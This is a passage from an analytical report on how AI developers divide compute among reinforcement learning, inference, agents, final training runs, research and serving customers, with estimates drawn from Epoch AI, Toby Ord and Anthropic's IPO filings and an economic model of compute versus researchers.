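| Reinforcement-learning compute, o1 to o3 | 10,000x | 26% to 88% |

The reinforcement-learning line is half as steep as the inference line, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 (100 squared) times the training compute. Ord also argues that most of the improvement from ordinary models to reasoning models came from longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised scores somewhat at a fixed answer length, but it mainly taught the model to use answers about 30 times longer.

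His comparison with pretraining is rougher. He cites two estimates that using about 1,000 times as much inference compute improves performance as much as using 100 times as much pretraining compute, which was roughly the increase between successive numbered GPT models up to GPT-4. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, the same improvement would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

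These poor returns didn't matter at first because developers started with so little reinforcement learning compute. The table shows how total training compute changes when reinforcement learning grows and pretraining stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning at the start, as a share of pretraining | Total after 10x | Total after 100x |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09x | 2.0x |
| 5% | 1.4x | 5.7x |
| 100% | 5.5x | 50.5x |

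Ord assumes that the first reasoning models were near the top row. Kourabi and Patel put Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5 percent and think Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably lower at launch. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the model had already reached the bottom row in July 2025. Ord concludes that from there a developer pays the full price for each further increase, and that most of the remaining gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money at every use.

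### The replies

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that tasks with many steps need long outputs, and that training doesn't seem to reduce the tokens those steps take. It mainly disputes the 10,000 figure, which rests on slopes read off a few points on charts without numbers. The slope also depends on the training method. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, their recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though at far smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the cost.

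The other objection is that inference costs don't stay high. Reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. *The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a later Epoch AI report that puts the decline at 13-fold a year, but that figure comes from one multiple-choice science test, and the cheap models that drive such trends tend to do better on tests than on other tasks.

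If inference prices fall five- to tenfold a year, a task that needs a hundred times the usual tokens would cost as much in two to three years as an ordinary task does today. The high cost of any given task would therefore be temporary. This helps a developer that wants to stay at the frontier less, because by then frontier tasks will be longer again.

The exact ratio between reinforcement learning and inference therefore deserves little weight, but the table above doesn't depend on it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute more than fivefold, whatever the slope. Ord has since said in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he considers every kind of compute scaling inefficient, because steady gains require exponentially growing inputs.

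### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI faced this choice between uses of compute in 2025. In February it released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet. The training run was too big for any one cluster of chips, so OpenAI spread it over several. According to the technical notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of the older GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, 10 times the price. In July OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 through its API, the service that other companies' software connects to, and in August it released GPT-5.

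GPT-5 was probably the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the new returns to post-training, the stages after pretraining that include reinforcement learning. Until late 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques then let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

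According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 mostly because it was short of time. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and it needs tasks that OpenAI hadn't yet collected. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

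Kourabi and Patel go further, saying that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. They also say that OpenAI had pretraining problems that it has since fixed, and that Google, Anthropic and xAI gained a good deal from larger pretraining runs in the same period. OpenAI's choice may therefore partly reflect its own difficulties rather than a general rule. These are all outside accounts, and OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

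Serving costs probably mattered as well, although Epoch AI isn't sure how much. For the price of one answer from GPT-4.5, a customer could get an answer ten times as long from a model priced like GPT-4o. On the o1 curve, ten times the inference compute raises a score from 20 to 50 percent. GPT-4o couldn't make good use of the extra length, but a model of similar size could after reinforcement learning. A very large model then had to outperform a smaller one that generated longer answers at the same price. OpenAI therefore probably spent part of what it saved on training GPT-5 on generating longer answers.

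Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. When several uses compete for chips, a developer gains most from the one that improves the product most in the time available. In early 2025, that was post-training on a model of moderate size.

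That advantage fades as post-training compute grows. Post-training compute was increasing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at a hundredth of the pretraining budget, it would catch up in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but there is too little data on closed models to check the prediction.

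### A hundred times the tokens, or a hundred tasks

A company that has already trained its model faces a similar choice about inference. Suppose its model solves 20 percent of a set of problems with one unit of compute each, say 10,000 tokens, and 80 percent with a hundred units each, as on the o1 curve. The company has a hundred units available.

| Use of the hundred units | Expected solutions | Units per solution |
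|---|---|---|
| One problem, with 100 times the tokens | 0.8 | 125 |
| A hundred different problems, at the normal length | 20 | 5 |

Spreading the compute across many short answers produces 25 times as many solutions. It is also faster. At 100 tokens a second, the short answers all arrive in under two minutes if they run at once, while the long answer takes nearly three hours. But someone who needs one particular problem solved has an 80 percent chance with the long run and a 20 percent chance with a short one. The long run makes sense for a security flaw or a difficult proof, where one solution is worth far more than 20 routine ones.

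The hundred units could also go to a hundred separate attempts at the same problem. At least one would almost certainly succeed if each had an independent 20 percent chance of success, but the attempts aren't independent. A score of 20 percent can mean that the model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the others, in which case repeating the attempts adds nothing. The developer also needs a way to pick out the correct answer. Software tests can do that for a program, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan.

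### From chatbots to agents

A chatbot reads a question and writes an answer, while an agent runs inside a program, called a harness, that lets it search files, run code and see the results. Harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code break large projects into pieces that a model can handle, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The extra compute goes into many rounds of acting and checking, which let the agent notice and correct its mistakes.

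Agents have become a large part of frontier AI developers' business. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic on production servers, and that in April 2026 businesses began spending more on OpenAI's agents than on ChatGPT.

These sessions use compute differently from chats. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its record of the task at each step, and the model needs the whole record every time. After 262 steps the record is 262,000 tokens long, but the model has worked from about 34 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. Servers keep the results of earlier processing in a cache, so they don't repeat most of the arithmetic. But they still have to store the cache and read it from memory for each new token, and this often limits an agent.

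Epoch AI based its Inference Performance Index on an agent workload with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones per request. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses the index to estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90 percent range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the details. Arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up half of the world's arithmetic capacity but about 73 percent of its capacity for agents. One GB300, a late Blackwell model, can do eight times the agent work of an H200 from the previous generation.

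At 4.6-fold a year, capacity for agents would grow a hundredfold in three years, but Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If growth settled at that rate, a hundredfold increase would take almost four years. The next generation of Nvidia chips should bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip instead of eight. The index also measures the hardware's theoretical performance, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half of that.

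More agent time hasn't made the results dependable. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index. Extra time helps less when the agent builds on an undetected error, and may also help less when the record of its work outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Ord points out that GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of a million tokens, and that a longer session has to replace some of its record with a summary. He guesses that the gains from further reasoning shrink beyond that length, though most published curves stop before reaching it.

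### Many agents at once

Splitting a task among several agents saves time and gives each agent a shorter record. Anthropic's research tool, in which several copies of Claude investigate different parts of a question, did 90.2 percent better on an internal test than a single copy of Claude Opus 4, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. The tool used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent and 15 times as many as a chat. Epoch AI attributes many such improvements to the additional tokens, so the 90.2 percent figure doesn't show how much better the group would do than a single agent given the same compute.

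A group of agents can sometimes use fewer tokens than a single agent. In *Agent swarm*, the AI hosting company Doubleword had one agent read through a large collection of files. The agent used 27.7 million tokens to cover about 7 percent of the files, and nearly all of those tokens went to rereading its own record. A group that assigned each file to one worker finished the whole collection with 5.6 million. Doubleword sells this kind of service and chose a task that divides perfectly, but a large reduction is plausible because a single agent rereads a record that grows as it works.

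Using several agents can make results worse when a task can't be divided. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, from Google Research, compared five ways of organizing agents across OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. On financial analysis, which can be divided, a group with a coordinator did 80.9 percent better than a single agent, according to a blog account of the study, *Stop Blindly Building AI Swarms*. On tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. The agents in a group had to pass on summaries of work that a single agent could see in full.

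Developers have begun to train models to divide work among agents. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, used reinforcement learning to train a coordinating agent while leaving the agents under it unchanged. According to Doubleword, Moonshot reported a gain of 17.8 points over a single agent on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and a 4.5-fold reduction in waiting time. Large engineering projects are harder. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an experiment at the coding-tool company Cursor in which a group of agents built a web browser from scratch. Lin calls the experiment a successful proof of concept, but says the result fell far short of polished software.

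### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same performance with more training and less inference, or the reverse. Epoch AI puts this into a simple model:

output ∝ I × T^c

T is the compute used to train a model, and I is the compute used to run it. Doubling I runs twice as many copies of the model, which do twice the work. With ten times the training compute, the same work needs less inference compute by a factor of 10^c. Epoch AI thinks the exponent c is around 1 but is very uncertain. Ord cites estimates that 100 times the training compute is equivalent to 1,000 times the inference compute, which would make c 1.5.

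If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples the output, because there are twice as many copies and each gets twice as much done per unit of compute. A hundredfold increase in both would multiply the output by 10,000, which is hard to believe, and Epoch AI doesn't claim it. The trade works over a few orders of magnitude at most, and past some point more training no longer helps with a given job. The model also doesn't account for whether anyone wants 10,000 times as much of the same work. Within those limits, it gives a company with more compute a reason to increase both kinds, since output would grow more than proportionally.

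The trade also explains why companies with huge data centers build small models. Under the corrected Chinchilla scaling law, a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss by training on 2.6 times as much text, which takes about 30 percent more training compute. But running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for every token, so the smaller model needs half as much compute to serve. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, this saving exceeds the extra training compute.

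The same formula shows that more training text can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. To match Chinchilla's loss, a model a quarter of its size would need 21 times the text and five times the training compute. A model an eighth of its size could not reach that loss with any amount of training text.

Distillation gets around some of this. A developer has a large model write solutions and trains a smaller one to imitate them, which takes less compute than having the small model find them by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that below some size a model is probably too small to be a good general agent. Distilled models can still be good enough for routine work, and they use much less computing capacity. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that up to nearly two billion agents could soon exist, but only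 if they run on models that need little compute.

A large model can therefore be worth training even if few customers use it directly. It can write training examples for smaller models, and the developer can keep it for tasks where a better answer justifies the price. This use of large models also makes it harder to compare training compute between models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, since some of a large model's compute arguably counts toward any model trained on its output.

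## How a developer divides its compute

A frontier developer divides its compute among four main uses: experiments and other research (including much safety research), final training runs, employees' own use of finished models, and serving customers, both paying and non-paying. A hundredfold increase in compute gives each use a hundred times more only if the developer keeps the same proportions, and the available accounts show those proportions changing a good deal within a year or two.

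### Equal value at the margin

Economics has a standard rule for dividing a limited supply. Let c₁ to c₄ be the compute that goes to the four uses, C the total, and v₁ to v₄ the value that each use produces. The company wants to maximize

v₁(c₁) + v₂(c₂) + v₃(c₃) + v₄(c₄), with c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = C

and the total is highest when

v₁′(c₁) = v₂′(c₂) = v₃′(c₃) = v₄′(c₄)

where v′ is the value of one more unit of compute in that use. Suppose another thousand chips would be worth $3 million a month in experiments and $2 million serving customers. The company should then move chips from customers to experiments. Researchers run their best experiments first, so each further batch of chips is worth less to them. The company drops its least valuable customer work first, so each further batch costs it more. It should stop when the two are equal, at perhaps $2.5 million.

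Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, or $6.84 of revenue per dollar of serving cost. This average doesn't prove that Anthropic should have moved chips from research to customers, because the next customer might have paid less than the average one, and each dollar of research might have brought in more than $6.84 of later revenue.

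Whether the best proportions change with the size of the budget depends on how quickly returns shrink. Suppose each use produces value in proportion to c^e, where c is the compute it receives. If the exponent e is the same for every use, the best proportions are the same for any budget. Now suppose a company has only two uses, research with an exponent of 0.5 and serving customers with an exponent of 0.3. Ten times the compute then multiplies the value of research by 3.2 and the value of serving by 2. If an even split was best at the original budget, a company with a hundred times as much compute should give research about 162 times as much as before and customers about 38 times as much, which raises research's share to 81 percent. These exponents are invented, but they show how a modest difference in returns can substantially change the best split when the budget grows this much.

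### Why companies can't follow the rule exactly

A company can divide a fixed number of chips efficiently, but it can't buy chips until the last one is worth exactly what it costs, because it has to order them before it knows how much demand there will be. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its revenue grew fourteenfold in one year, so a forecast made that far ahead can be badly wrong. When demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price than it pays under long-term contracts. It presumably expected the extra chips to be worth at least that price.

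Some compute is also better suited to inference than to training. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same step and have to exchange results before the next one begins. If a tenth of them take twice as long and all get the same amount of work, the other nine tenths sit idle half the time. Slower chips matter much less for inference, where separate groups of chips can serve separate customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the mix of chip generations in Colossus 1, the data center that Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, made it poorly suited to training frontier models, and that Anthropic uses it for inference. So Anthropic can't simply move all of its Colossus capacity to a larger training run.

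The pools partly overlap, though. In its announcement of a chip deal with Google and Broadcom, Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and can match each job to the chips that suit it best. Axios' *AI's compute wars* cites a source who says the company schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest. Moving work between day and night is a simple way to get closer to equal value at the margin, because a chip that customers value highly in the afternoon may be worth almost nothing to them at 3 a.m.

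The rule also assumes that a developer can move compute in small amounts, which isn't true of a final training run. Half of a planned run doesn't produce half of the model's value, so the developer may have to reserve a large block of chips for months.

Research is the hardest use of compute to budget for, because nobody knows its value in advance. A company can see within hours what customers pay for more capacity, but an experiment may take months to affect a product, and most never do. If one experiment in twenty leads to a large improvement, the average value depends almost entirely on that one, and the company learns little from nineteen failures in a row about whether its research budget is too large. The split between research and customers therefore depends partly on how much better the company's leaders think models can still get.

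### How little goes to final training runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Final training runs for released models, including GPT-4.5, took only about $500 million of the research budget. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the analysis for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research compute to sell shares in Hong Kong.

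| Developer | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, second half of 2024 and first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The research totals for the Chinese companies come from their accounts, but the shares are estimates. Denain and Wu took each released model's training FLOP and converted it into money with the formula

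cost = FLOP / (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's on-paper speed that a run achieves. Training an illustrative model with 10²⁴ FLOP, on chips with an on-paper speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and at 25 percent utilization, takes 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million. Prices between $1.50 and $3.00 and utilization between 15 and 35 percent were all plausible for pretraining, so the cost estimate for a single run could be off by a factor of two in either direction. The two researchers also compared each year's spending with the models released one quarter later, because a developer pays for the research behind a model before releasing it.

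MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models' training lowers the company's share to 12.2 percent, but that is too low because the total still includes any research MiniMax did for those models. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy ideas that already work. Z.ai doesn't fit this pattern, though MiniMax may.

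These are also shares of spending, which can differ from shares of computation. Chips used for experiments lose more time to waiting, debugging and recovery from failed jobs. If a final run took 10 percent of the money and achieved twice the utilization of other research, it would account for about 18 percent of the operations.

Even so, final runs use less than half of the compute in all three cases, so the size of the largest training run is a poor guide to the total compute used to develop a model. A competitor that could learn which experiments worked might match the model with much less.

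### Research and customers

The split of compute between research and serving customers varies much more between developers than the share used for final training runs. Epoch AI compared the Chinese companies with Anthropic, using the Chinese companies' accounts and press reports about Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to publish before selling shares, has since provided better figures.

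| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 29% |
| Anthropic, 2025, from press reports | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | at most $1.02 billion | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $2.38 billion | at most 27% |
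| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. Z.ai's research figure covers fees to outside computing companies and omits research hardware it owns. Anthropic's total is broader and includes cloud fees, data center costs, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic's prospectus is also still preliminary, and the November 17 version, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that its information may change.

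Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's research category as mostly compute for training and research, plus any use of Claude inside the company. The figures for customers come from the cost of revenue, which is what Anthropic spends to run Claude for paying customers. They are upper limits because they treat all of that cost as compute. They exclude free access, which Tom's Hardware estimates cost at most $119 million in the first half of 2025 and $640 million a year later. Including free users, the customers' share is at most 49 percent in the earlier period and 34 percent in the later one, which is still a large fall. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, cites a similar figure from the Financial Times, that about a quarter of Anthropic's capacity goes to paying customers.

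Internal use of Claude could in principle explain the shift, since Anthropic counts it as research. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that employees use Claude to run experiments, process training data, automate safety audits and write code. The monthly value of this usage, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, roughly doubling every month. In April, it passed the company's monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock.

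However, list prices are far above the cost of the compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. If personnel expenses were $100 million in April and internal usage doubled every month, internal use would have consumed about $115 million of compute from January to June, or 2 percent of the research category. By September it would have consumed nearly $500 million a month, or 14 percent of Anthropic's compute bill. The $100 million is a guess, but even if the figure were three times as high, internal use would still be a small part of the research total in the first half. Training and experiments therefore probably account for most of the shift toward research in that period. By the autumn, internal use may have become a major use of compute.

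OpenAI seems to have moved in the opposite direction, toward inference. Research took about $9 billion of its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill in 2025, which leaves up to 45 percent for inference, compared with 29 percent the year before. So developers don't all shift their compute the same way as it grows.

### When revenue grows faster than compute

In July 2026 Dwarkesh made an argument about what has to give when a developer's revenue grows tenfold a year but its compute only triples. At least one of three things has to happen: profit margins rise, compute gets more expensive, or the developer uses a larger share of its compute for inference. The argument is close to an accounting identity:

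revenue = chips × cost per chip × serving share × revenue per dollar of serving cost

The last term equals 1/(1 − m), where m is the margin, the fraction of revenue left after paying for serving. If revenue grows tenfold and the number of chips threefold, the product of the other three terms has to grow 3.3-fold. An increase in the margin from 80 to 94 percent would be enough on its own. So would an increase in the serving share from 27 to 90 percent, or a more than threefold increase in the cost of a chip.

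Dwarkesh doubts that margins will rise into the mid-90s, because competition limits them. He also thinks developers will resist using most of their compute to serve customers, because that would amount to admitting that better models are no longer worth the investment. He instead expects compute to become more expensive as models become more useful. He calculates that an H100 that could do the work of a software engineer would be worth over $250,000 a year at today's wages, about 15 times its current rent. He isn't convinced by the objection that millions of such engineers might lower the value of each one.

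Anthropic's accounts allow a test, although they give only total spending and don't separate the number of chips from their cost.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8x |
| Serving share, at most | 44% | 27% | 0.6x |
| Revenue per dollar of serving cost | $1.14 | $6.84 | 6.0x |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14x |

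Dwarkesh wrote that all three changes were already happening. His evidence that the share of compute used for inference was growing came from OpenAI, where it probably did grow. At Anthropic that share fell, which held revenue back, but margins made up the difference by rising from 12 to 85 percent.

Margins can rise without higher prices, for example when better software lets the same chips serve twice as many customers at the same price. The 85 percent margin doesn't subtract the fees that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep when they sell Claude through their cloud services. After partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept 66 percent. A company can't repeat a rise from 12 to 85 percent, so further growth has to come more from the other terms.

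Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give some support to the prediction of more expensive compute. The company's compute costs had fallen from 201 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. They then rose from about 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 58 percent in the third, as compute spending grew by about three quarters and revenue by less than half. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the short-term purchases to the company's swing from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million loss. Another cause was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, which Hindustan Times notes is larger than the loss itself. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which accounts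 for such items, fell less sharply, from about 19 to 15 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

Dwarkesh's premise of tenfold annual revenue growth also looked weaker by then. Revenue grew 47 percent over the quarter, or about 4.6-fold a year. If compute triples, the other terms together need to grow only by half. The slowdown could mean that customers wanted less or that Anthropic had too few chips to sell them more. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's and expects growth to pick up again. Hindustan Times' report that demand exceeded capacity points to a shortage. Both may have contributed.

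### Usage limits

The compute shortage causes usage limits and outages for customers. Axios reports that Anthropic capped usage during peak hours because its servers couldn't keep up, and that OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. Anthropic's prospectus says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute.

A company that runs short of compute could raise prices until demand falls to what it can supply. Usage limits also ration compute, though they are less visible in the company's accounts. Many business customers pay for each token, so serving them more brings in more money. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so their extra use takes up Anthropic's compute and earns it nothing until they renew. By the marginal rule, a company with too few chips should limit its heaviest subscribers first, though it risks losing them to a competitor with higher limits.

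Anthropic could end many of these limits by moving chips out of research, which took at least two and a half times as much compute as serving paying customers did in the first half of 2026. It hasn't done so, which suggests that its leaders value research very highly or that some research chips are hard to use for serving customers. It could also have bought more chips in advance, but Amodei has signaled that he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much capacity, according to Axios.

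More efficient models also ease the shortage. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency, while preserving margins. If Anthropic's serving cost per task fell by the same proportion, the same chips could do about 1.7 times as many tasks. At recent growth rates, usage would absorb that extra capacity in a few months.

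### Dividing a hundredfold budget

In 2024, about 7 of every 100 units of OpenAI's compute spending went to final training runs, 64 to other research and 29 to inference. Starting from that split, the table shows three ways to divide a budget a hundred times larger, or 10,000 units, with each use's growth in brackets.

| Use | Same shares | Half for inference | Larger final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
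| Final training runs | 700 (100x) | 500 (71x) | 2,130 (304x) |
| Other research | 6,400 (100x) | 4,500 (70x) | 4,970 (78x) |
| Inference | 2,900 (100x) | 5,000 (172x) | 2,900 (100x) |

In the middle column, final runs still take a tenth of research compute. In the last column they take 30 percent.

The natural assumption that the shares stay the same requires customers to spend much more. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $68 billion a year. If it spent a hundred times as much on compute, with the same serving share and margin, its revenue would have to reach $6.8 trillion a year. A hundredfold increase in capacity would require less revenue if chips became cheaper. If customers don't buy enough, the company has to accept lower margins, put more of its compute into research or buy less compute.

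Final runs can grow much faster than the budget because they start as a small share of it. A developer with OpenAI's 2024 split could double its final runs by giving up about a ninth of its other research. But larger runs bring diminishing gains. Under the scaling law for pretraining, tripling a run, as in the last column, lowers the reducible loss by only about 15 percent, and the developer in this example would have to give up more than a fifth of its experiments to do it. Much of a developer's algorithmic progress comes from those experiments. If losing a fifth of them delayed a year's progress by even a few months, the larger run could produce a worse model than the smaller one would have.

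## What more compute does to the pace of AI research

Experiments need researchers as well as chips, because someone has to decide what to test and interpret the results, so a hundred times the compute won't necessarily make research a hundred times faster. The speedup depends on how much extra chips can make up for a shortage of researchers and, increasingly, on how much of the researchers' work AI agents can take over.

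### From an idea to a final training run

Researchers usually test a new idea first on a small model, where a test takes little compute. They then try the ideas that work on larger models, and test a few at close to full size before building them into a final training run. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how researchers design the improvement, write the tests, build the software to run them at scale, catch bugs and merge the successful ideas into the main run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

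In 2024, OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for other research as for its final training runs. If a developer with that ratio splits its research compute evenly between experiments a thousandth and a tenth the size of its final run, it can run 4,500 of the small ones and 45 of the large ones. If its compute then grows a hundredfold, and the final run and the experiments grow in proportion, it can still run only 4,500 and 45. It can run a hundred times as many experiments only if their size stays the same.

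That matters because small experiments sometimes fail to predict what happens in large models. An AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on small models could have dropped it.

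Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates compound to an eightfold gain and a nearly hundredfold one. Cunningham's team adds that the gap may exist partly because developers expected to have more compute every year and so developed methods that suited larger models. A developer whose compute stopped growing might find more improvements at the scale it already had.

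### How far chips can replace researchers

Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields:

R = (a·C^r + (1−a)·L^r)^(1/r)

R is research effort, C is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute. The exponent r equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. When σ is zero, compute and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions, like aircraft and pilots. They are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes C^a × L^(1−a).

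This example uses equal weights (a = 0.5) and raises compute from 1 unit to 100 while the other input stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and R = 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 2. If σ is 2, then r is 0.5 and R = (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100x compute | 10,000x compute | 100x compute, 3x researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 5.8x |
| 1 | 10x | 100x | 17x |
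| 2 | 30x | 2,550x | 34x |

At an elasticity of 0.5, more compute alone can at most double research effort, and the first hundredfold increase gives nearly all of that gain. Tripling the research staff after that increase almost triples research effort. At an elasticity of 2, the same hiring adds only about 14 percent. If compute and staff both grow a hundredfold, so does research effort, whatever the elasticity.

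More research effort doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard equation from growth economics:

yearly change in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and a company's current effort would double A in a year. With ten times the effort, A would grow by a factor of 11 in the first year, 1.9 in the second and 1.5 in the third. A single jump in compute therefore produces a burst of progress, and research effort must keep growing to sustain the pace.

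### Two estimates from the same data

The main attempt to measure the elasticity at AI companies is by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They reasoned that a company keeping its costs down will use more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, and that the strength of this response reveals the elasticity:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

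K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and p the price of a unit of compute. Fitting the equation to 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 gave an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like strong substitutes. With that elasticity, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise research effort about 35-fold in the equal-weight formula.

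A second version of the estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra experiments would add nothing without extra researchers. If the final run grows as fast as research compute, the number of these experiments doesn't grow.

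The two versions give different results because the prices they use moved in opposite directions relative to salaries. Compute became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it were a good substitute for researchers. But frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive. (If the price of compute halves while the largest run grows fourfold, an experiment of that size costs twice as much.) Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

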